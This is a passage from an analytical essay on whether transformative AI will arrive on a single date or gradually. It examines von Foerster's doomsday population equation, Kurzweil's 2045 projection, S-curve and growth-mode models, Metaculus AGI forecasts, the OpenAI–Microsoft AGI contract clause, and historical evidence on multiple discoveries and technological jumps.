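This is the growth equation with p very close to 2. The typical error over two thousand years was about 7 per cent, which is impressive for a formula with three fitted numbers. The formula also implies that each doubling of the population takes about half the time left until doomsday, so the doublings get shorter in the same way as the machine generations.

Popular Science lists population milestones that can be used to test this. The population reached one billion in about 1800, when 227 years were left, so the next doubling should have taken about 114 years, but it took 127. The formula gives about 50 years for the doubling from two billion in 1927, which took 47. For the doubling from four billion in 1974, it gives about 27 years, so the population should have reached eight billion in about 2001, but it didn't until 2022.

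The formula looked good for decades after publication. The historian Alan MacEachern found that in the 1970s and 1980s it predicted population better than most demographers did, according to Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026). Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1987 piece in Science called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, says population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, while MacEachern has it starting to fall behind in about 1993. The gap then widened quickly. For a month before doomsday, the formula gives about two trillion people, while the real figure is about 8.3 billion.

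The precise day was partly a joke. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that the authors gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years either way, and that von Foerster chose 13 November partly because it was his birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he didn't really expect an infinite population.

Even the five-and-a-half-year margin was too narrow, because it allowed for uncertainty in the equation's numbers but not in its form. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the curve, and suggests trying a doomsday in about 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99. This curve also fits reasonably well, so the same history is roughly compatible with curves that reach infinity more than seventy years apart.

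The biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Population growth peaked in the early 1960s, a few years at most after the article came out, though nobody knew it at the time. The demographer Dean Spears told the magazine that the boom had come mainly from keeping more children alive. Once most children survive, survival rates can rise little further, and families tend to have fewer children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

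So the formula fit two thousand years of data, and its predictions were successful for thirty years, even though it left out the reason for the recent growth.

One version of the loop runs through technology. More people have more ideas, better ideas support more people, and both grow ever faster. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that this loop broke when population growth slowed, because societies were no longer turning extra wealth into extra minds at the old rate. He suggests that AI might repair it by turning money into researchers. This is a reasonable account of how p might rise above 1 again, but it depends on how well machines do research, which we can't learn from old population figures.

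### Kurzweil's 2045

Kurzweil's date, probably the most famous, is based on a smooth exponential rather than a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. He calls this exponential the law of accelerating returns and builds it from a succession of S-curves, one for each technology as it takes off and levels off. In computing, the sequence ran from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Fisher and Severini describe how he extends the resulting curve back through human evolution and the origin of life to the first structures after the Big Bang.

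A cascade of S-curves doesn't have to add up to an exponential. Suppose each technology makes computing ten times cheaper before it levels off. If a new one takes over every ten years, the long-run trend is exponential. If each one lasts half as long as its predecessor, the trend reaches infinity at a finite date. If each one lasts 20 per cent longer than its predecessor, progress slows even though new technologies keep arriving. Kurzweil therefore has to explain why successors would arrive on schedule, and his main evidence is that they have done so before.

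Kurzweil set out the basis for the 2045 date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated that a human brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second, and all living human brains together about 10^26. He then projected the fall in the price of computing to the mid-2040s, when a thousand dollars would buy 10^26 calculations a second. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computers at that price, each year's purchases would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He considered this change profound enough to call it the Singularity.

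The date depends on his choice of a billion times human capacity as the threshold. In his projection, a thousand dollars buys one brain's worth of computing in the early 2020s, and the amount it buys grows ten-billion-fold over roughly 25 years. A threshold of a million would put the Singularity about seven years earlier, and a trillion would put it about seven years later, or slightly less if the trend speeds up. The curve itself doesn't change in 2045. The date also depends on treating computing capacity as intelligence, and as Vinge recognised, the software could take much longer.

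### Modis and the missing ceiling

Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts from S-curves, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the bottom of an S for an exponential. He argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, his chapter in the collection by Eden and colleagues, that natural growth runs into limits. The usual equation for this is

dA/dt = rA(1 − A/M),

where M is the ceiling and r is the growth rate when A is small. Growth is nearly exponential at first, fastest when A is half of M, and close to zero near the top.

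Such a curve is very hard to identify from its early part. If A starts at 1 and grows at 5 per cent a year towards a ceiling of 100, it reaches 2.67 after twenty years. The exponential reaches 2.72, and the curve with p = 1.1 reaches 2.87. The first will level off, the second will grow forever and the third will become infinite in year 200, but at year twenty they differ by only about 7 per cent, the same as the typical error in von Foerster's fit.

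Modis had earlier found that both kinds of curve could be fitted to the shrinking gaps between milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to modern technology. He preferred the S-curve, which implied that change was already about as fast as it would ever be. But someone has to decide which events to list as milestones, and people remember recent events in more detail than ancient ones. Kurzweil has the same problem because he uses similar lists.

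Kurzweil replies that he already accepts the S-curves. He thinks one technology's plateau doesn't limit the next, and that the ultimate physical limit on computing is extremely far away. This is a good answer to anyone who predicts the end of progress from one ageing technology, but it doesn't show that the next technology will arrive in time. Engineers could also get stuck well short of the physical limit.

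Modis has also had trouble predicting ceilings. In 2005, he fitted S-curves to the number of internet users and published the result as *The End of the Internet Rush*. About one person in six was online that year, compared with about three in four now. Part of the growth came from cheap smartphones reaching people who had never owned a computer, so one S-curve followed another, much as Kurzweil would have expected.

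### Faster growth without an infinity

In Hanson's model, growth can speed up enormously without becoming infinite. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he fitted a series of exponential growth modes to about two million years of estimated world output, with one mode each for hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled about every 250,000 years in the hunting mode, every 900 years in the farming mode and every 15 years in the industrial mode. The growth rate stays constant within each mode and rises when a new one takes over.

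The jump from hunting to farming made growth nearly 300 times faster, and the jump from farming to industry made it 60 times faster. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that something like this could happen within a century. The evidence is weak because there have only been two jumps, and the figures for the distant past are largely guesswork.

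An economy that doubled every month would grow about four-thousandfold in a year. People living through it would surely see it as a break in history, but output would be finite on every day of that year. No single date on the curve would mark the change, although a historian could point to the few years in which the new mode of growth took over.

Hanson's model avoids infinity because he doesn't assume new modes keep coming. Suppose they did, and each one lasted for eight doublings and grew a hundred times faster than the last. A mode that doubled every month would last eight months, the next about two and a half days, and the one after that about 35 minutes. Infinitely many modes would be over before the end of the ninth month. Good's generations, each half as long as the one before, would also fit an infinite series into a finite time. In both cases, the infinity comes from assuming the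 pattern never stops.

### What happens before the infinite date

An equation that gives an infinite value on some date must stop describing the world before then, but we can't tell from the equation how long before, or what will happen instead. Von Foerster's population equation failed more than thirty years before its date, as growth slowed and families got smaller.

A different process could follow the same curve for longer and then depart from it in a very different way. Suppose machine generations take two years, then one, then six months, as in the earlier example, but building and testing a new machine always takes at least a month. The first five generations take just under four years, and every generation after that takes one month. Machine speed never becomes infinite, but it doubles twelve times a year. Whether a real process would end up like this or like the population curve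 depends on what limits it, such as how long it takes to build a chip factory or run an experiment.

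## Why a single date appeals to writers, forecasters and companies

A growth curve gives a date only if somebody chooses a threshold, as Kurzweil did for 2045, or assumes that a pattern never stops. People still name dates, partly for reasons that have little to do with growth. A date improves a story and lets forecasters score their predictions. For almost seven years, the terms of an agreement between two of the largest companies in AI also depended on a date.

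### Deliverance on a particular day

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium, Wired magazine's founding executive editor Kevin Kelly compares the Singularity with the Rapture, as he says others have before him. Many evangelical Christians expect the Rapture, when Jesus will return and believers will go straight to heaven without dying. Kelly thinks Kurzweil's Singularity offers almost the same hope, that bodies will be repaired, minds will become vastly wiser, and anyone who stays alive until about 2040 need never die.

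The date matters for a promise like that, because people who die the year before miss it. If medicine added a few months to everyone's life each year, there would be no single date to wait for. Kelly doubts that the promise follows from superintelligence, since greater intelligence might not overcome death quickly and a person's mind might not transfer well to anything else.

Fisher and Severini list several critics who accuse Kurzweil of arguing in a religious way. He has called the Singularity our "destiny", and when asked in a documentary whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Fisher and Severini also cite the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn, who found strong similarities, and possibly a direct historical link, between the ideas of believers in the Singularity and those of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who thought evolution was heading towards a final point of unity.

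The religious comparison fits Kurzweil much better than Vinge, who feared a hard takeoff and did not promise salvation. It also concerns the form of the prediction, which real events can share. A nuclear war would start on a particular day and end the world people knew, but that doesn't make it a religious idea.

Novelists like a single moment because a machine waking up is easier to dramatize than thirty years of slightly better software. Vinge's "opaque wall" across the future began as a problem science-fiction writers had with their settings.

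### Why the wall always looks close

Kelly's other argument is about charts. Suppose a quantity doubles every ten years, and someone draws it on an ordinary chart that ends today and is just tall enough for today's value. The line was at half that height ten years ago, a quarter twenty years ago and about 3 per cent fifty years ago. It looks like a long flat stretch followed by a wall at the right-hand edge. Anyone who had drawn the chart a century earlier would have seen exactly the same shape, with the wall in their own time. Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing one in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was upon him. (Franklin had been dead for ten years, but the point stands.)

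Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart has a related problem. It plots the time between major events against how long ago they happened. Both axes are logarithmic, so the stretch from a million to a hundred thousand years ago is as wide as the stretch from a thousand to a hundred. If someone lists about as many events in each stretch, the gaps between events shrink in proportion to how long ago they happened, and the points fall on a straight line running towards the present. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the present, and when the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, it implied that the singularity was due immediately.

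Kelly isn't quite right to treat this straight line as a sign of exponential growth, because an exponential is straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. But his complaint is sound. The chart measures time backwards from "now", so it will point to now whenever someone draws it, as long as they list recent events in more detail than old ones.

Kelly goes too far when he concludes that the singularity is "meaningless". His argument works, as he says, "as long as you are in exponential growth". On the p = 2 curve, which became infinite in year 20, someone fitting the equation in year 10 would get the same date as someone fitting it in year 19. Even an exponential crosses a fixed level only once, and the ability to do everything a human researcher can do is a fixed level, because it doesn't move as machines improve. Kelly has still shown that a steep chart is no evidence that a break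 is close.

### Questions that need a year

Surveys and forecasting sites need events that someone can later confirm happened. Two judges would probably disagree about when AI had "transformed the economy", so organisers ask instead about a system that passes particular tests. Respondents then have to give a year, even if they expect a slow change with no special year.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on expert surveys to conclude that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century. Fisher and Severini point out that people who take the subject seriously are more likely to answer such surveys. Only 31 per cent of those approached answered the more recent survey, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. This could have shifted the predicted year, but the wording of the survey already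 guaranteed that there would be one.

The website Metaculus collects and combines its members' forecasts. Its best-known question on AI is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). Anthony describes artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "rather difficult to precisely define", and uses a somewhat lower bar based on existing benchmarks. A single system has to pass a Turing test by convincing judges in conversation that it is human, do well on a school mathematics exam and a set of language puzzles, and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge.

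A second question, about the "first general AI system", is harder. A copy on Longterm Wiki gives the tests, which include a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to catch the machine out, and the assembly of a model car. The middle forecasts for the two have moved as follows:

| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
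| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Mid-March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| Late July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

In July 2026, the choice of definition therefore made a difference of about four years to the forecast date. The requirement to build a model car may account for much of that gap. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022) forecast May 2029 for a similar conversation test on its own, four years before the forecast for the full set of tests. The comparison is rough because different people answered the two questions. But a machine that could do all of a scientist's thinking would still fail the full set if it couldn't handle small plastic parts.

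The weaker milestone also receded. Over eleven months, its forecast date moved back by sixteen months, from about twenty months ahead to about twenty-five, while the stronger milestone came closer. This looks like Kelly's mirage, but it may be because somebody has to run those particular tests on one system and publish the results, and AI companies have little reason to test their systems on an old Atari game.

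Both questions are designed to produce a single date. If a system needs four abilities, and they arrive in 2023, 2024, 2026 and 2031, the answer is 2031. That day might be quite ordinary, because only the last ability would be new.

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters put a 50 per cent chance on the first general AI system arriving between October 2028 and June 2045. News stories usually give only the middle date. But even the full range describes uncertainty about when the system will arrive, and it would be the same whether the arrival took an afternoon or a decade. A forecaster who is certain that general AI will emerge gradually between 2028 and 2045 has no way to enter that forecast.

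Taken at face value, the answers can also put events in a strange order. The same Metaculus page asked how long it would take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence, and the median answer was about 33 months. Adding that to October 2027 puts superintelligence in the middle of 2030, three years before the forecast for the first general AI system. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 332 people had answered the question about superintelligence. Still, the forecasters seem to have been dating several different events that readers would take for one.

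### The race and the contract

Fisher and Severini argue that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to be first. Vinge had said that competition would drive the technology forward, and they add that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors think it is.

They argue this without measuring it, and their argument is more about inevitability than timing. But the pressure is much stronger if the transformation happens all at once. Suppose one company is three months behind another in building the same thing. If progress comes in many small advances, the leader sells a better product for three months until its rival catches up. If everything depends on the first machine that can outthink its rivals, a three-month lead may be worth the whole market, and the company behind has a reason to skip safety tests. A company that wants billions from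 investors also has a reason to describe the future as depending on that one machine.

The companies can benefit from this and still be sincere. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress that people in policy circles often see talk of AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, but that the scientists and engineers working on it consider it an entirely serious goal.

OpenAI and Microsoft went further and wrote AGI into a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause to July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide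 when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence would not cover the resulting system. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that the clause was originally meant to keep such powerful technology out of commercial use.

The companies then had to decide how to tell when AGI had been achieved. According to documents obtained by The Information, whose report Willison quotes, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test is very different from the charter's, because a system could outperform people at most work long before its owner found a way to earn that much from it.

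Microsoft and OpenAI changed the procedure again in October 2025. Under the terms in Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Less now depended on the declaration, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. But those rights would stop being exclusive at AGI, and so would Microsoft's arrangement to give developers access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. OpenAI would also share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, which is presumably why they wanted outside judges.

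The clause no longer appears to be in force. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a cap on the total, and that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison took the quoted phrase to mean the end of the clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel, or any formal duty for OpenAI to announce AGI. Malik's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026) reported in July that the companies had revised their partnership again, but the loss of exclusive access was already part of the April terms.

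While the clause lasted, a declaration would have moved a great deal of money on one day, however gradually the technology had improved. The companies eventually replaced it with the calendar years 2030 and 2032. The immediate reason seems to have been commercial rather than a loss of belief in a single moment. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service and that Microsoft thought this might break their existing contract.

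### One inventor, one date

Popular history encourages people to expect a single moment by reducing long developments to one inventor and one date. Many people credit James Watt with inventing the steam engine, but Thomas Newcomen's engines had been pumping water from mines for more than half a century when Watt patented his major improvement in 1769. Steam then took several more decades to overtake water power in British factories. Crediting one inventor can be as arbitrary as choosing one date, because several people have often arrived at the same invention independently.

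The same thing is probably happening to ChatGPT. Many accounts date the present AI boom from its release in November 2022, but Google researchers had published the transformer, the design ChatGPT relies on, in 2017, and OpenAI had been selling access to an earlier language model since 2020.

Short accounts of history are easier to remember and teach, and anniversaries need a specific day. People who learned history as a list of inventions with dates may well expect the next great change to be another entry on the list. This is a guess about how people reason, but it would explain why a forecast with a single date sounds natural.

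In the story of Watt, people invent a break in hindsight, but Kelly thinks the arrival of language really was a break, one that people could see only afterward. He imagines some cavemen eating round a fire 100,000 years ago, when one of them announces, "Hey, you guys, we are TALKING!" The joke is that nobody could have noticed language arriving, because the path to it was continuous.

Records can sometimes show whether a change was sudden or gradual. Historians can check how much coal engines burned per unit of work each year and see whether the figure changed suddenly, but they have no comparable records for the origin of language.

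Kelly then predicts that life over the next hundred years will seem ordinary to the people living it, even as something new takes shape. But the cavemen missed the change because it was slow. People noticed the atomic bomb at once, and they would surely notice a takeoff that lasted less than a hundred hours. Kelly assumes that the change will be gradual, which is what he needs to show.

### Motives and evidence

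The appeal of a single date doesn't show that a single event won't happen. An insurance salesman sells more when people worry about fire, but the risk of fire is still real.

The appeal of a single date affects how much weight to give other people's confidence. Suppose a commentator would name a date 90 per cent of the time if a sudden break were coming, and 80 per cent of the time if it weren't, because dates sell books either way. Someone who gave a sudden break even odds should then raise that estimate to only about 53 per cent on hearing a date. The popularity of a date is therefore weak evidence for a sudden break, and the case for one has to rest on the arguments.

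The incremental view also has its attractions. Fisher and Severini describe an academic world that has long been reluctant to discuss the Singularity at all, so a scholar risks less by ignoring it. Modis, who fits S-shaped logistic curves to a wide range of subjects, says he has probably carried out "the greatest number of logistic fits" of anyone in history. That experience might lead him to see a limit to growth where there isn't one.

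Dated questions also make forecasts easier to measure, because once the tests are in writing, nobody can quietly change what they meant by AGI. The Metaculus question about the interval between weakly general AI and superintelligence comes close to testing the two views directly. Its forecasters put a 50 per cent chance on the interval being between about nine months and eleven years. Nine months would fit the single-event view fairly well, while eleven years would look much more like a phase of gradual progress.

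Some decisions need a threshold even when the underlying change is smooth. People mature gradually, but the law sets a minimum voting age. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such a plan has many thresholds, and it can work only if the steps are far enough apart for people to stop between them.

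## Small steps and sudden jumps in science and engineering

The incremental view rests on the claim that each advance builds on many earlier ones. An advance therefore can't come long before the ones it depends on, and once they exist, somebody will make it fairly soon. If this is right, several people should often have the same idea at about the same time.

### Discoveries made more than once

The American sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any particular inventor. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace, for example, both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. Kelly (2009), in *Progression of the Inevitable*, remarks that if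 Darwin had died on the Beagle voyage, we would now celebrate Wallace as the sole genius behind the theory.

In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that those made only once are what need explaining. For instance, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were unknown after his death until other people made them again. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, added that scholars had been rediscovering this idea for at least a century and a half.

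His hypothesis is hard to test, because a scientist who reads that a rival has solved the problem will usually stop working on it. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that the lists of cases show independent discovery is possible but not how common it is, because nobody compiled a matching list of discoveries made once. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), Clancy tentatively estimates that 2 to 3 per cent of scientific discoveries are simultaneous, and that an invention has perhaps an 8 per cent chance of being reinvented within ten years. A researcher writing for INSEAD Knowledge looked for papers that later authors cite side by side, and found 10,927 pairs that share credit for a discovery, a small number compared with the many millions of papers scientists have published.

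Calling a discovery "inevitable" also assumes that enough competent people are working on the problem. Merton notes that we usually know which scientists made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So we don't know how many competent people a problem needs before somebody is likely to solve it within, say, ten years. If funders tried to avoid duplication by paying for only one team, the discovery could become "anything but inevitable". Similarly, Merton thought that other people would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them.

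Independent discovery is good evidence that preparation largely determines when an advance happens, but not that the advance is small, since two people can take the same large step in the same year.

### Inventions without a birthday

S. Colum Gilfillan argued that the steps are small. Godin's *Innovation Without the Word* counts him and his colleague Ogburn among the first academics to study technological innovation systematically. In *The Sociology of Invention* (1935), Gilfillan described an important invention as a "perpetual accretion of little details", probably without a beginning, a completion or definable limits. His favourite example was the ship, whose history he traced from the floating log to the vessels of his day. The ship had no single inventor, because people added keels, sails, rudders, steam engines and propellers over thousands of years, and each of those has a similar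 history.

This is a fair description of how inventors work, but it would fit almost any invention, because a historian who looks closely enough can always find smaller details. It also doesn't limit how much performance can improve when the last detail is in place.

In *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), the engineer Stephen Kline and the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg called it a serious mistake to treat an innovation as a well-defined thing that enters the economy on a precise date. Most important innovations change drastically after people start using them, and the later improvements may be worth far more than the original. The aeroplane, for example, could reasonably be dated to 1903, when the Wright brothers flew, to 1914, when a scheduled airline began carrying passengers across Tampa Bay, or to 1936, when the DC-3, which could make money from passengers alone, entered service.

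Kline and Rosenberg also rejected the idea that innovation runs in one direction, from research to development to production to sales. Customers find faults, engineers go back to the design, and fixing a fault sometimes requires new science. The date of the scientific discovery therefore isn't the date of the innovation either, and some innovations came before the science that explained them.

Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, also grew out of decades of earlier work. Developers train them with backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection in a network of artificial neurons contributed to an error, so that a computer can adjust them all. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in 1970, Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks a few years later, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986. Computers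 at the time were too slow to train very large networks. Graphics processors, developed for video games, solved much of this problem because they do many simple calculations at once, as backpropagation requires. In 2012 researchers used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, a network that easily won the main image-recognition contest.

The transformer suited these chips because it let them process all the words of a training passage in parallel. It relied on attention, a technique other researchers had introduced three years earlier. In 2020, OpenAI researchers reported that prediction errors fell in a regular way as models, data and computing power grew, which gave companies a reason to spend much more. Reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good answers, then helped turn text predictors into usable assistants. From 2024, developers also used it to train models that work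 through long problems step by step.

No single item on this list would have produced ChatGPT, but the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) may have jumped along the way. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Microsoft's largest model had four months earlier. Commenters on Nuño Sempere's post *A prior for technological discontinuities* disagreed about whether this was a break from the trend. Even if it was, GPT-3's errors in predicting text seem to have stayed on the existing curve.

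### Whether progress gets harder

Scientific progress speeds up if each discovery makes the next one easier, and slows down if people make the easy discoveries first. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves expected it to slow down. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argued that human-level machines would need not only faster hardware but also software based on a detailed scientific understanding of the brain. They thought a "complexity brake" would slow this understanding, because as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to go further and their theories become more complicated. They therefore argued that a Singularity by 2045 would require breakthroughs whose timing nobody can predict.

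Kurzweil replied within days, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and only about half of that concerns the brain. He also argued that software improves as fast as hardware. One planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

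The genome argument is weak, since a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand, as the one page of rules for chess does. The planning problem is better evidence, but it is one favourable case. Methods for sorting a list have improved far less, because one that von Neumann devised in 1945 was already close to the mathematical limit for sorting by comparison.

Kurzweil has been closer to right than Allen and Greaves on their main premise, that advanced AI requires first understanding how the brain works. AI developers have built systems that write, program and prove theorems without that understanding. But research in general could still slow as it grows more complex, which Allen and Greaves call the "complexity brake", and economists have tried to measure whether it does.

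The best-known attempt to measure research productivity is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They treat a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. If the number of researchers doubles and the growth rate stays the same, research productivity has halved. To count researchers consistently, they divide research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers.

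"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35 per cent or so a year from the early 1970s, while research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 7 per cent a year. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. The paper also found declining research productivity in medicine and in work on crop yields.

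The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. An early Intel processor had 2,300 transistors, so a 35 per cent improvement added about 800. On a chip with two billion transistors, the same improvement adds 700 million. Productivity measured in transistors per researcher has risen sharply. But percentages are the right unit for an argument about the Singularity, because the question is whether growth rates rise.

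In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, Bloom and his co-authors' figures imply that p is about 0.8 for chips if the number of researchers stays fixed, and well below zero for the whole economy. Both values are too low even for exponential growth. Moore's law stayed exponential because the industry kept adding researchers, which raised k. Anyone who projects the trend forward has to assume that the industry will keep adding researchers or that machines will take over the work.

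Nordmann (2008), a philosopher of science, complains in *Singular Simplicity* that believers in the Singularity extend the curve of Moore's law indefinitely and then apply it to biology, nanotechnology and the cognitive sciences. He argues that the law predicted progress in chips so well partly because the industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums on keeping to it. Chip engineers also expected to run into physical limits eventually.

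One of Nordmann's examples is communication between brains and computers. In 2002, people could send a computer 2 bits a minute with their thoughts, and by 2006 they could send 40, enough for five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that the method would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that the limit was the concentration it took to send each bit, and that removing it would require a much better understanding of how thoughts correspond to processes in the brain.

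The technology did improve enormously, though not when the enthusiasts predicted. In 2023, two American teams reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. Neural networks decoded the signals for attempted speech directly, so users didn't have to concentrate on each bit.

Nordmann also doubts that progress has accelerated. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb. He was born in 1956 and thinks he has seen less, mainly computing and the contraceptive pill. His readers answered with long lists of newer inventions. Neither side measured anything, and the lists depend on what each person thought important.

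### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for jumps in measured quantities. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivers at once. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new design takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the new design is 95 years ahead of the trend.

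The answer depends on which trend the researcher fits to the earlier data. If the quantity had been growing by 2 per cent a year instead of 2 units, going from 600 to 800 would take about fourteen and a half years. The same design would be only nine and a half years ahead, just under the ten years that AI Impacts requires. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers normally assumed a straight line or an exponential and didn't search for better fits.

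They examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them of more than a century. Many of these came from data so sparse or noisy that a surprising point wasn't very surprising. The researchers therefore picked out the "robust" jumps, which in their judgement clearly broke an established trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events that caused robust jumps of more than a century:

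| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
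| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 (military loads) |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit of mass | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
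| 1987 | The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some famous inventions produced no clear jump in progress. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. Doctors already had an effective drug, though it was terrible to take. Eli Whitney's cotton gin may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are poor, and American cotton production was growing just as fast before it. After the printing press, book production in Western Europe began doubling every 43 years instead of every 104, a large change in the growth rate but without a clear jump.

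Several of the ten events involved a threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it starts out extremely fast, at roughly 7,000 knots by Grace's estimate. Rockets could therefore improve steadily for years without affecting the record for the fastest ocean crossing, and the first one to get across was bound to break it by a huge margin. Grace adds that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this.

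Other jumps happened because somebody wanted an extreme version of something that few people needed. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. Germany used it mainly to frighten Parisians. This may be why jumps were common in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are useful but not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, including the less certain ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7.

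How much faster the telegraph was than a ship depends on the length of the message. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship, which took about nine days to cross, was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable also failed after about a month, and there wasn't another working one for eight years.

The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes in general, so it compared the ship with the Royal Navy's largest warships. Those warships had been growing along a curve that reached infinity in the late 1860s, much like von Foerster's population curve. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve, instead of about 400. It couldn't have been much further ahead, because the curve reached infinity about that many years later. The ship ran at a loss for years, and on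 many measures nobody built a larger one for about four decades.

### The atomic bomb

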